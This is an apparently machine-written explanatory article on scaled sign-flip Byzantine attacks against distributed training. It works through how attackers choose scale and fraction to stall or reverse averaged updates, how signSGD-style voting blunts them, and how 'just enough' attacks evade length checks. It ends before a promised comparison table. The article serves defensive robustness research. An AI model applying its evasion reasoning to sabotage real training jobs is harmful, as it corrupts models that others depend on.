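# Scaled sign-flip attacks on signSGD and other distributed optimisers

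## What does the attacking worker send?

In distributed machine learning, many computers, called workers, train one model together. Each worker calculates how the model should change and sends its answer to a central machine, which combines the answers into one update. In a scaled sign-flip attack, the attacking worker reverses the sign of its answer, multiplies it by a positive factor and sends the result. If the central machine averages the answers, a few attackers using a large enough factor can push the model in the wrong direction. In signSGD, each worker sends only a plus or a minus for each parameter, and the majority decides. The factor doesn't change the sign, so it has no effect on the vote, and the attack's influence depends on how many workers take part in it.

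### The training set-up

A model's parameters form a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, and its loss $F(x)$ measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient $g = \nabla F(x)$ is also a list of $d$ numbers, which give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. A small step against the gradient, from $x$ to $x - \eta g$, therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

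Computing an exact gradient takes a full pass over the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses an estimate $\tilde g$ from a mini-batch, a small random draw of examples. The estimate is correct on average, but each draw has some error. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error in coordinate $i$, then $|g_i|/\sigma_i$ is that coordinate's signal-to-noise ratio, and a mini-batch four times as large halves $\sigma_i$. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, tracked this ratio while training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 benchmark with mini-batches of 128. By roughly the fortieth pass over the data, the ratio had fallen below about 1.15 in every coordinate, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

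Distributed training shares out the work of estimation. There are $n$ workers, each a machine that computes gradients on its share of the data, and a server. In every round the server broadcasts the current parameters $x_t$, worker $i$ returns its estimate $\tilde g_i$, and the server takes a step along the average:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde g_i .$$

Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, which is a large part of why people add machines. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) generalises the update by replacing the mean with an arbitrary function of the workers' vectors. This function is the aggregation rule, and most proposed defences are new choices of it.

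A Byzantine worker may send anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. It covers accidents as well as malice. Blanchard and colleagues list software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets alongside deliberate attackers in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of their work.

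### One bit per coordinate

In signSGD with majority vote, a worker keeps only the sign of each coordinate of its estimate. The server adds up the signs, takes the sign of the total, and sends that back:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_i)\Big).$$

Each parameter moves up or down by exactly $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's magnitude, unless the vote on it is tied.

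Signum is signSGD with momentum. Worker $i$ keeps a running average $m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\tilde g_i + \beta m_i$ and votes with $\mathrm{sign}(m_i)$. Bernstein and colleagues suggest a learning rate of 0.0001 and $\beta = 0.9$, which averages over roughly the last ten rounds. Setting $\beta = 0$ recovers signSGD. The distinction matters when reading their paper because its convergence theorem for voting under attack assumes no momentum, while its large attack experiment on the ImageNet image collection used Signum.

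signSGD is attractive because it reduces network traffic. An ordinary gradient takes 32 bits per coordinate and a sign takes one, so each message shrinks by a factor of 32. For ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, each worker sends about 3 megabytes per round instead of about 100. The server's reply is equally small, whereas the other gradient compression schemes that Bernstein and colleagues knew of did not keep the reply compressed.

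The speedups were smaller than the factor of 32. Communication, including packing the bits, was often four times faster than with a standard library. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet across 7 to 15 cloud machines took about 25% less time, but test accuracy was slightly worse. On a language-modelling task, an epoch (one pass over the data) finished about three times sooner than with Adam, a popular optimiser, but each epoch improved the model less, and after two hours the two methods performed about equally well.

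The other motive for voting was robustness. A single worker can ruin an average by sending an infinite gradient, but in a vote it gets only one vote per coordinate, like every other worker.

### The message and its three free choices

In a scaled sign-flip attack, a Byzantine worker sends

$$-c\,v, \qquad c > 0,$$

where $v$ is a gradient or an estimate of one and $c$ is the scale. The attacker has three things to choose: whose gradient $v$ is, how large $c$ is, and how many workers $f$ out of the $n$ take part. The ratio $\alpha = f/n$ is the attacker fraction. All three choices presuppose control over the outgoing message. Someone who can only tamper with a worker's training data can swap labels, say, but cannot dictate the vector that results.

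The easiest choice of $v$ is the attacker's own mini-batch estimate. The worker runs the normal training code and multiplies the output by $-c$ before sending it. It doesn't need to see other workers' messages. Bernstein and colleagues include this attacker in a formal class called blind multiplicative adversaries. These adversaries may multiply each coordinate of their estimate by any number, but must fix the numbers before seeing the estimate. The class also includes workers that only rescale their gradient and workers that randomise its signs.

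A blind attacker can accidentally help the optimiser. When its mini-batch gives the wrong sign on a coordinate, reversing that sign produces the right one. Increasing $c$ does not prevent this, because the message $-c\,\tilde g$ has mean $-c\,g$ and noise $c\,\sigma_i$, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not depend on $c$.

If $f$ attackers collude, they can reduce the noise in $v$ to $\sigma_i/\sqrt{f}$ by averaging their estimates and all sending $-c$ times the result. They need a private channel and enough time within the round to share their estimates, but they still don't need to observe the honest workers.

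To use the mean of the honest workers' gradients, the attacker has to read the $n-f$ messages those workers send, by tapping the network or breaking into the server, and then submit its own message before the round closes. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) distinguish inner product manipulation, which assumes that the attackers know the honest mean, from sign flipping, which assumes no knowledge of other workers' updates.

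When all workers draw from the same data, reading the honest workers' messages may give the attackers very little advantage over pooling their own gradients. If 12 of 25 workers are Byzantine, pooling leaves the attackers with noise of $\sigma_i/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29 of a single worker's, and reading the 13 honest messages leaves them with $\sigma_i/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.28. The advantage is larger when there are fewer attackers, since three of them pooling in a group of 25 reduce the noise only to 0.58. It is also larger on heterogeneous data, where the honest workers' gradients differ even without noise. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) tested one such division of a handwriting dataset, in which each pair of workers held the images of a single digit. An attacker reversing its own gradient there would mostly make the model worse at recognising one digit.

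The last candidate for $v$ is the true gradient $g$, which has no sampling noise. Computing it takes a pass over every worker's data, or at least a very large sample from the same distribution. In practice, it appears in proofs and captions. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses it to introduce its attack, then substitutes the honest mean in the experiments.

Researchers call an attacker omniscient when it knows the honest messages or the true gradient. The usual definition, which has hardly changed since Blanchard and colleagues used it in 2017, adds knowledge of the aggregation rule and the ability to coordinate. Li, Liu and Yi (2026) still use it in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*. This is the right attacker to assume in a proof, because a guarantee against it also covers every weaker one. In experiments,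 blind reversal is an easier test, and a defence that survives it may still fail against an omniscient attacker. Bernstein and colleagues concede that their blind class is not the most general but defend it as a model of network faults, which seems fair, since a faulty machine does not read other workers' messages.

The attacker can easily set the scale $c$ if the message format carries magnitudes, but choosing an effective value is harder. Whether a given $c$ reverses an average depends on the attacker fraction, so the attacker needs at least a rough idea of $n$ and $f$. Against other rules, the best scale depends on the rule. Xie and colleagues found that a large reversal breaks the coordinate-wise median, while a small one breaks Krum, which selects the single message closest to its neighbours.

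Each attacking worker is a machine that an adversary has to compromise, or enrol where outsiders may join. Most theory assumes that fewer than half the workers are attackers ($f < n/2$), but not always that the same workers misbehave throughout. The experiments in *Fall of Empires* replace a randomly selected subset of the gradients in each iteration. To do this on real machines, an adversary would have to tamper with messages in transit or control far more than $f$ workers.

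A Byzantine minority can also supply most of the messages the server uses. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, study asynchronous training, where the server updates the model whenever any message arrives. One Byzantine worker can then send many messages in a row, possibly under forged identities, and there is no round in which honest messages could outnumber them. A related problem arises in federated learning, where the workers are devices holding private data. These systems usually select a random subset of devices each round, and the subset can contain a Byzantine majority even when the whole population does not. To rule this out, Li, Ngai and Voigt had every device take part in every round.

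### Where the attack comes from

The first version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper, from March 2017, proved that one fully informed Byzantine worker can make any weighted average of the messages equal any vector it chooses, provided every weight is non-zero, but it reported no attack experiments. The conference version later that year included an attack called "omniscient". *Fall of Empires*, by Xie and colleagues, quotes its description, in which the attacker "proposes the opposite vector, scaled to a large length".

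In February 2018, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta adopted the name in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* for attackers who replace some gradients with the sum of all the gradients times a large negative number. In the same group's *Phocas* (May 2018), 6 of 20 workers sent the negative sum of the correct gradients multiplied by $10^{20}$. With 14 honest workers, this is $-1.4 \times 10^{21}$ times the mean of the correct gradients.

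A scale like that tests only whether an aggregation rule throws out extreme outliers. Plain averaging fails immediately, but any server that checked the length of incoming vectors would pass. The other versions from 2018 were milder. Chen, Wang, Charles and Papailiopoulos tested DRACO, a defence that relies on redundant gradient computations, against a "reversed gradient" and other attacks. According to *Zeno++*, the name "sign-flipping" and the factor of $-10$ come from a 2018 paper by Damaskinos and colleagues on asynchronous training. Bernstein and colleagues also used $-10$, with blind attackers, and Li and colleagues used $-4$ in *RSA*.

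*Fall of Empires* rejects the idea that longer vectors make stronger attacks. In some of its experiments, attacking workers send the mean of the honest gradients, reversed and scaled to a tenth of its size, which is small enough to pass for an ordinary gradient. The paper attributes Krum's earlier success against the omniscient attack to the attackers' vectors being too large.

### Names and formulas

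The attack has no standard name in the literature. "Bit-flip", "reversed-gradient", "negative-gradient" and "sign-flipping" can all describe the same message, and the same name can refer to scales that differ by a factor of ten. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, use "Bit/Sign Flipping" for a plain negation with $c = 1$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, in their work on Byzantine-resilient non-convex training, also leave the reversed gradient at its original size.

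| Source | Name in the source | Message | Scale $c$ | Byzantine / all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Phocas* | Omniscient | minus the sum of the correct gradients, scaled | $10^{20}$ (on the sum) | 6 / 20 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Negative adversary | minus own estimate, scaled | 10 | several counts / 7 |
| *Zeno++*, after Damaskinos and colleagues | Sign-flipping | minus own gradient, scaled | 10 | 4 or 8 / 10 |
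| *RSA* | Sign-flipping | minus own true message, scaled | 4 | 4 or 8 / 20 |
| Bolatov and colleagues | Bit/Sign Flipping | minus own gradient | 1 | 3 / 20 |
| Bolatov and colleagues | Mimic | minus the honest mean, scaled | 2 | 3 / 20 |
| *Fall of Empires* | Inner product manipulation | minus the honest mean, scaled | 0.1 to 10 | 11 or 12 / 25 |

The symbols differ as well. *RSA* uses a negative constant $\sigma$ where this table has $-c$, although $\sigma$ usually means noise. *Fall of Empires* calls the scale $\epsilon$ and includes a run at $\epsilon = -10$, in which the attackers send ten times the honest mean in the correct direction. Li, Ngai and Voigt use the same symbol for inner product manipulation but test it at 0.5 and 100, so a defence that withstands the attack in one paper may never have been tested against the version in another. "Mimic" is the most misleading entry. Elsewhere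 it means copying an honest worker's message, but Bolatov and colleagues have their attackers behave honestly for 50 iterations and then send $-2$ times the honest mean, which is a scaled sign flip by an omniscient attacker.

The same formula can be applied to different quantities. In ordinary distributed SGD, the attacker reverses a gradient. In *RSA*'s own method, workers send their local copies of the model, so the attacker sends $-4$ times a set of parameters, while the rival methods in the same comparison receive $-4$ times a gradient. In federated averaging, devices take several training steps before reporting, and Li, Ngai and Voigt apply the flip at every step. The attacking device takes each ascent step from a new point, so its final upload is not the exact negative of an honest update. In Bernstein and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the attackers take the sign of their gradient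 and then negate it, so the attack has no scaling factor. Their factor of 10 comes from a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several selected messages.

"Bit-flip" has two further meanings. One is the corruption of bits inside a floating-point number. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Flipping the sign bit in every coordinate gives exactly the attack with $c = 1$. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.01 keeps the sign but multiplies the number by $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Such damage may hit different coordinates on different workers. Xie and colleagues considered this pattern in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, where bad values can fall anywhere in the table of workers and coordinates.

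The other meaning comes from hardware security, where the attacker alters a few weights of a finished model in memory by inducing physical faults, for instance by accessing neighbouring memory rows so rapidly that stored bits change. This attack involves no workers, gradients or votes. For the attack described here, the name is literally accurate only in signSGD, where the whole message consists of sign bits, so flipping a bit flips a sign.

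## How does a scaled reversal turn an average around?

Take the simplest case, in which all workers hold the same data and there is no sampling noise. The $n-f$ honest workers send the true gradient $g$, and the $f$ Byzantine workers send $-cg$. The server's average is

$$\frac{(n-f)\,g - f\,c\,g}{n} = \big(1-(1+c)\,\alpha\big)\,g .$$

The average is still a multiple of $g$, and the attack changes only the multiplier, $m = 1-(1+c)\alpha$. The factor is $1+c$ because each attacker withholds its own honest contribution and cancels $c$ others.

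A small step along this average lowers the loss by about $\eta\, m \lVert g\rVert^2$, so the sign of $m$ decides what happens. While $m$ is positive, the model still improves, but more slowly. It stalls at $m=0$, which the attackers reach with the scale

$$c = \frac{n-f}{f} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Above that scale, $m$ is negative and each server step raises the loss. The scale equals the number of honest workers per attacker. Among 25 workers, a lone attacker must multiply its reversed gradient by 24 to stall training, while 5 attackers must each multiply theirs by 4, and 12 attackers by only 1.08.

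An unscaled flip has $c=1$ and leaves $m = 1-2\alpha$, which is positive whenever the attackers are a minority. Even with 12 attackers out of 25, the average still points the right way, at 4% of the gradient's size. An unscaled flip by a minority can therefore make training with an undefended average very slow, but it can't reverse the average's direction.

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie and colleagues call an aggregation rule tolerant if the inner product of the true gradient and the expected aggregate is at least zero. For the attacked mean, this inner product is $m\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the mean fails to be tolerant exactly when $c$ exceeds $(n-f)/f$. The definition is lenient at the threshold itself, where the mean still counts as tolerant although the average is zero and the model learns nothing.

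### Five attackers among 25 workers

With $n=25$ and $f=5$, the multiplier is $1-0.2(1+c)$. The average is therefore $0.6g$ at a scale of $c=1$, zero at $c=4$, and $-1.2g$ at $c=10$.

The loss $F(x)=x^2/2$ has its minimum at zero and its gradient is simply $x$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each round multiplies $x$ by $1-0.1m$. Starting from $x=10$, training goes as follows:

| Attack | $m$ | $x$ after 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
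|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 3.49 |
| $c=1$ | 0.6 | 9.40 | 8.84 | 8.31 | 5.39 |
| $c=4$ | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| $c=10$ | −1.2 | 11.20 | 12.54 | 14.05 | 31.06 |

At $c=1$ the model needs about 1.7 times as many steps to get equally close to the minimum. Without noise, the attack has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so the server could undo it by raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.167. At $c=10$ the model diverges at any positive learning rate, and a smaller rate only slows the divergence.

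The growth in the last row speeds up because a quadratic's gradient gets larger with distance from the minimum. A neural network's loss has a more complicated shape, so for a network the example predicts the direction of travel but not the speed.

### Tests that cannot reverse the mean

Many published experiments stay below the threshold. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, and their attackers sent the honest mean reversed, at scales of 1 and 0.1. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, used an unscaled flip with several attacker counts. They took it from Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, who also tried reversals shrunk to 0.6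 and 0.7 of the gradient's size. Putting these settings into the formula gives the share of the gradient that would survive in a plain average:

| Test | Byzantine / all workers | $c$ | $c$ needed to stall | Gradient left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolatov and colleagues, plain flip | 3 / 20 | 1 | 5.7 | 70% |
| Bolatov and colleagues, "Mimic" | 3 / 20 | 2 | 5.7 | 55% |
| Malinovsky and colleagues, weak reversal | 5 / 25 | 0.1 | 4 | 78% |
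| Malinovsky and colleagues, plain flip | 5 / 25 | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 / 25 | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 11 / 25 | 1 | 1.3 | 12% |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, MNIST | 5 / 15 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, shrunken reversal | 4 / 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, plain flip | 4 / 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 20% |

A defence that does well in such a test may do no better than the average it replaces. Malinovsky and colleagues compared averaging with a robust alternative, the geometric median, using three optimisers, each in clean training and under three mild attacks, two of which were the reversals in the table. Averaging matched or beat the geometric median in all twelve combinations. They point out that the attacked average was still a positive multiple of the honest mean. Under stronger attacks, including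 a reversal at $c=5$, the geometric median did better.

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran plain averaging only without attackers, as a benchmark for their defences. Their comparison therefore does not measure how much harm the flip would have done without a defence.

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost in the slowed regime. Their defence expels suspicious workers and averages the messages of the rest. It expelled no workers when reversals were scaled by 0.6, so the server was in effect taking a plain average with 36% of the gradient left. After 140 passes over CIFAR-10, the model reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 91.7% when trained on the honest gradients alone. The loss was larger on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes. The model reached 60% there, compared with 68% under the plain flip, a reversal large enough for the defence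 to detect.

### What noise adds

Real workers send noisy estimates. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one worker's estimate in one coordinate. A blind attacker's message then has variance $c^2\sigma^2$. If the workers' errors are independent, the variance of the server's average is

$$\frac{n-f+c^2 f}{n^2}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The average of 25 honest workers' messages would have variance $0.04\sigma^2$. If 5 of the 25 are attackers at $c=1$, the variance is the same, because reversing a number doesn't change its spread, but the signal falls to 60% of its original size. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take mini-batches 2.8 times as large. At $c=4$ the signal is zero and the variance is $0.16\sigma^2$, four times the all-honest value. At $c=10$ the variance is $0.83\sigma^2$, so the average of 25 messages is almost as noisy as a single honest one.

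At the stall point, the model follows a random walk. In the quadratic example with $c=4$, each step moves $x$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.04\sigma$, and nothing pulls it back towards the minimum. The typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches $4\sigma$ after 10,000 steps.

If the attackers pool their estimates before sending them, the server's average doesn't change, because five copies of the pooled estimate add up to the same total as the five separate estimates. But if they can read the honest messages, they can send $-c$ times the honest mean, which makes the server's average exactly $m$ times that mean, noise included. At $c=4$ the 5 hostile messages cancel the 20 honest ones, and the model doesn't move.

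On heterogeneous data, blind attackers cannot cancel the honest gradient so neatly. If $\bar g_H$ is the average gradient on the honest workers' data and $\bar g_B$ the average on the attackers' data, the server's expected average is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar g_H - c\,\alpha\,\bar g_B .$$

A scaled reversal can make the average zero only if the gradient from the attackers' data points in the same direction as the honest gradient. Otherwise, the part of the honest gradient that is missing from the attackers' gradient remains in the average, whatever the scale.

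### Enormous messages and barely sufficient ones

An attacker who uses a huge scale does not need to know $n$ or $f$, but the attack is easy to detect. Allen-Zhu and colleagues consider detection so simple that they exclude such messages from their analysis by assumption. If honest estimates always lie within $V$ of the true gradient, the server can flag any message more than $2V$ from the majority.

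The more difficult case is an attacker that sends just enough to stall training. The message $-cg$ lies $(1+c)\lVert g\rVert$ away from the true gradient. At the stall point $1+c$ equals $1/\alpha$, so the distance is $\lVert g\rVert/\alpha$. It fits within the honest range $V$ whenever

$$\lVert g\rVert \le \alpha V .$$

For 5 attackers out of 25 to blend in, the gradient must be no longer than a fifth of the largest honest error. Early in training it may be longer than that, which makes the attackers stand out. As the model approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks but the mini-batch noise remains, so the same attack becomes hard to distinguish from an honest gradient computed on an unrepresentative mini-batch.

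Better-informed attackers are also harder to detect. Suppose the noise in one honest estimate is typically five times as long as the gradient, which makes an honest message typically 5.1 times as long as the gradient. A blind attacker at $c=4$ multiplies its noise along with its signal, so its message is typically 20.4 times as long as the gradient. Five attackers that pool their estimates average away some of the noise and reduce this to 9.8. Attackers that reverse the mean of the 20 honest messages reduce it to 6.0. All three attacks remove the same amount of signal from the average, but a simple length check is likely to catch only the first two. Attackers using the third could be detected because their messages are identical, although they could disguise this by adding a little noise.

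### Capping the averaged update

A common precaution against sudden large updates is to cap their length. If the average is longer than some limit $\tau$, the server shrinks it to length $\tau$ without changing its direction, so an average that points uphill still points uphill.

In the quadratic example with $c=10$ and a cap of 1, $x$ rises by 0.1 per step. It reaches 11 after ten steps instead of 31, and 20 after a hundred steps instead of more than 800,000. This gives an operator time to notice the rising loss and go back to a saved model. Once the length of the average exceeds the cap, increasing the scale further has no effect. But the model still never reaches the minimum, and the cap also slows honest training: without attackers, ten steps bring $x$ from 10 to 9 with the cap and to 3.49 without it.

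Capping each message before averaging is a different defence, because it removes the attackers' extra weight before their messages are combined with those of the honest workers.

Muon, the optimiser that Malinovsky and colleagues studied, goes further than a cap by rescaling the averaged momentum so that the size of the step hardly depends on the length of the average. A reversal at $c=5$ by 5 of 25 workers leaves an average of only $-0.2g$, but Muon turns it into a full-sized step in the wrong direction. In each round of one of their experiments, the attackers sent either this reversal or one of three other kinds of attack, whichever did the most damage. Muon with plain averaging fell from 88.7% accuracy to 10.0%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, but the drop can't be attributed to the reversal alone.

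### Undefended averaging under attack

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. They trained image classifiers across 20 devices, of which 4 or 8 were attackers that multiplied their updates by $-4$. Li and colleagues had used the same counts and scale in *RSA*. The formula gives $m=0$, the stall point, with 4 attackers and $m=-1$ with 8. Plain averaging ended at 10% accuracy in both cases on all three datasets.

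This agrees with the formula but doesn't distinguish between its two predictions. All three datasets have ten classes, so a model that has learned nothing scores about 10%, and a model whose loss the attackers have driven up may score the same. The training loss would distinguish the two cases. The formula is also only approximate here, because each device trained for ten passes over its own data before reporting, and the devices held different mixtures of classes.

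A comparison in the same paper supports the cancellation account. When the 4 attackers sent random noise scaled to the size of their updates, plain averaging still reached 82% to 83% accuracy on MNIST and 76% on CIFAR-10. Noise with a mean of zero removes the attackers' contribution but leaves $m=0.8$, so the average keeps the honest signal. In another test, up to 9 devices attacked, but only in some rounds. The honest rounds in between did little to help plain averaging, which ended at 10% accuracy on the two easier datasets and 13% on CIFAR-10.

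For *Zeno++*, Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier asynchronously with 10 workers, a learning rate of 0.1 and attackers that sent $-10$ times the gradient. The formula gives $m=-3.4$ for 4 attackers and $m=-7.8$ for 8. With 8 attackers, undefended asynchronous SGD failed, as expected. This is weak evidence about scaling, because 8 attackers out of 10 can reverse an average with any scale above 0.25, including a plain flip. The runs with 4 attackers are more informative, because 4 attackers need a scale above 1.5. The paper's discussion of those runs compares its defence with an earlier one and with unattacked training, but doesn't cover the undefended optimiser under attack.

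The formula doesn't strictly apply to asynchronous training, where there is no average to reverse. Because of the random delays, a worker may also have computed its gradient on an older version of the model. Successive steps also compound. In the quadratic example with a learning rate of 0.1 and no delays, an honest message multiplies $x$ by 0.9, and a reversed one at $c=10$ doubles it. One attacker among ten workers would slightly reverse an average, with $m=-0.1$, but if the ten messages arrive one at a time, they multiply $x$ by $0.9^9 \times 2 = 0.77$, and the model still approaches the minimum. With 4 attackers the factor is 8.5 and with 8 it is 207, so both calculations predict failure in the settings Xie and colleagues chose.

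If the lone attacker sends two messages for every nine honest ones, the factor rises from 0.77 to 1.55 and training diverges.

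## Does taking signs cancel the scaling?

Taking signs cancels the scaling if the system reduces each worker's message to signs before combining the messages, so $-0.01g$ and $-1000g$ count as the same vote. If the server averages full-precision gradients first and then takes the sign, the scale still affects the result, and a single attacker can reverse every coordinate.

Suppose there are seven workers, the number Bernstein and colleagues used in their attack experiments. For one coordinate, the six honest workers have positive values that sum to 6.0, and the seventh sends −10. The average is $(6-10)/7 = -0.57$, so a server that averages the values and then takes the sign moves the parameter the wrong way. If the workers send signs instead, the vote is 6 to 1 for the right direction, and it would be the same if the attacker's value were −10,000.

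Taking the sign after averaging keeps every step at its normal length, but it also makes the attack all-or-nothing. Without noise, the attacked average is $m g$, where $m$ is the multiplier from the previous section, so its sign in each coordinate depends only on the signs of $m$ and $g$. A lone attacker among seven workers needs a scale above 6 to reverse the step. At $c=5$ the server takes the same step it would have taken without the attacker, and at $c=7$ it takes a full step in the opposite direction. Mini-batch noise makes this threshold less sharp, because a weakened average is more likely to have the wrong sign in some coordinates.

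### Lion with the sign before or after averaging

Lion is an optimiser that keeps a running average of gradients and steps by the sign of a mixture of that average and the current gradient. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Lion for Communication Efficient Distributed Training*, compared both orders. In their Global Lion baseline, the server averages the workers' gradients and then applies Lion to the result. In Distributed Lion, each worker keeps its own running average $m_i$, sends only the sign vector $\delta_i$, and then updates $m_i$:

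$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_i + (1-\beta_1)\,\tilde g_i\big), \qquad m_i \leftarrow \beta_2 m_i + (1-\beta_2)\,\tilde g_i ,$$

with default values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$.

Ordinary distributed training averages the gradients before they reach the optimiser, so swapping in Lion gives the global version. Knowing the optimiser's name is therefore not enough to tell whether scaling matters.

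In Global Lion, the scale also affects how long a single message does damage. Suppose the honest gradient in one coordinate stays at 1 and the running average has settled at 1. An attacker sends one hostile message, then behaves honestly. If the message pulls the server's average for that round to −100, the model takes one wrong step and recovers. If it pulls the server's average to −1000, the running average falls to −9.01 and then closes only 1% of its gap to 1 per round, so the model moves the wrong way for about 220 rounds. In Distributed Lion, the running averages contain only the workers' own gradients, so a hostile message enters only one vote.

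Liu and colleagues let the server combine the sign vectors either by majority vote or by averaging them and using the average as the step. Every message has size 1 in every coordinate, so an attacker can at most replace a $+1$ with a $-1$. If the honest workers agree, the average of the signs is $1-2\alpha$ in the right direction, which is also the fraction of the gradient that an unscaled flip leaves in a plain average. With one attacker among seven workers, averaging shortens the step to 5/7 of its normal length, while voting keeps it at full length.

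The paper tested neither form with hostile workers, and its convergence theorems assume that all workers follow the algorithm and draw from the same data distribution. The experiments do suggest how moving the sign to the workers affects performance when all workers are honest. With 32 workers training a 760-million-parameter language model, validation perplexity (lower is better) was 14.66 for both Global Lion and the voting form, and 14.69 for the averaging form. On ImageNet, the larger of two image models reached 80.99% accuracy with Global Lion, 80.79% with voting and 81.13% with averaging. These were single runs, so the small differences mean little, but there is no evidence of a serious loss of accuracy.

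### SignMuon and the format of a vote

*SignMuon* (Mishra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to Muon. Muon replaces each layer's momentum matrix with its polar factor, which has the same singular directions but has every non-zero singular value set to 1. Reversing and scaling a matrix only reverses its polar factor, so the scaling has no effect here either, provided that each worker computes its own polar factor. In the Muon runs described earlier, the server averaged the workers' momentum before computing the polar factor. In SignMuon, each worker computes the polar factor of its own momentum and sends the signs of that factor's entries, and a majority vote decides the sign of each entry in the update.

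The paper describes two ways to count the votes. In one, the workers pack their signs into single bits and send them to each other, and each worker counts the votes itself. A bit can only represent $+1$ or $-1$, so the format enforces one vote per worker. In the other, the network adds up arrays of 8-bit integers and returns only the totals. An 8-bit integer can hold anything from −128 to 127, so the format allows a hostile worker to enter −100 instead of −1. With eight workers, the other seven contribute at most 7 to the total, so the hostile worker would decide every coordinate. A total outside −8 to 8 would show that something was wrong, but not which worker had caused it. Mishra and colleagues used the packed bits in their main pretraining comparisons. An implementation that sums integers could prevent the attack by checking each worker's entries before adding them.

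Mishra and colleagues did not test hostile workers either. They trained three language models with up to 1.56 billion parameters on three datasets, using eight GPUs and limiting each run to 30 minutes. SignMuon had the lowest average final loss of four sign-based optimisers in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Their main convergence theorem assumes that the probability of a wrong final vote, averaged over coordinates and weighted by gradient size, stays below one half, apart from a residual term. Attackers would raise that probability, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed to violate the condition. The paper also points out that a majority vote can be poorly aligned with the gradient even when each worker's own signs are well aligned.

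### Signs sent together with a magnitude

Discarding magnitudes can send the update the wrong way even when every worker is honest. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a stochastic gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its mean is 0.25, so ordinary SGD moves in the right direction on average, but the sign is wrong three times out of four. Adding voters makes this worse, and the majority of seven honest workers with independent gradients would be right only 7% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that gradient noise is symmetric with a single peak, and the distributions they measured on CIFAR-10 were close to that.

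Karimireddy and colleagues instead send the sign vector along with one number, the mean absolute value of the coordinates:

$$\mathcal{C}(p) = \frac{\lVert p\rVert_1}{d}\,\mathrm{sign}(p).$$

The message is still about one bit per coordinate. *Detached Error Feedback for Distributed SGD with Random Sparsification* (2020) calls this method "scaled SignSGD", where "scaled" refers to honest compression, not an attack.

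The extra number restores the effect of the attacker's scale. Because $\mathcal{C}(-cp) = -c\,\mathcal{C}(p)$, the compressor preserves the factor $c$, and the extra number applies it to all $d$ coordinates. If the server averages these messages and the honest workers agree, the attackers need a scale of $(n-f)/f$, the same as against a plain average.

A cap on the transmitted magnitude limits the damage. Let $s_i$ be the magnitude that honest worker $i$ sends and $\tau$ the largest magnitude the server accepts, with $\tau$ high enough to leave the honest messages alone. The honest workers keep control of coordinate $j$ if

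$$\Big|\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} s_i\,\mathrm{sign}(p_{i,j})\Big| > f\,\tau .$$

If all honest workers send the same magnitude $s$ and agree on the sign, the cap must be below $s(n-f)/f$. For one attacker among seven workers, that limit is $6s$. If one of the six honest workers disagrees because of noise, the honest sum falls to $4s$, and so does the limit. With a cap of exactly $s$, an attacker has no more influence than an honest worker, and the scheme becomes an average of signs like the one in Distributed Lion.

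The table compares the designs when six honest workers each hold the value 1 in every coordinate and one attacker sends $-c$. Each entry is the server's result for one coordinate.

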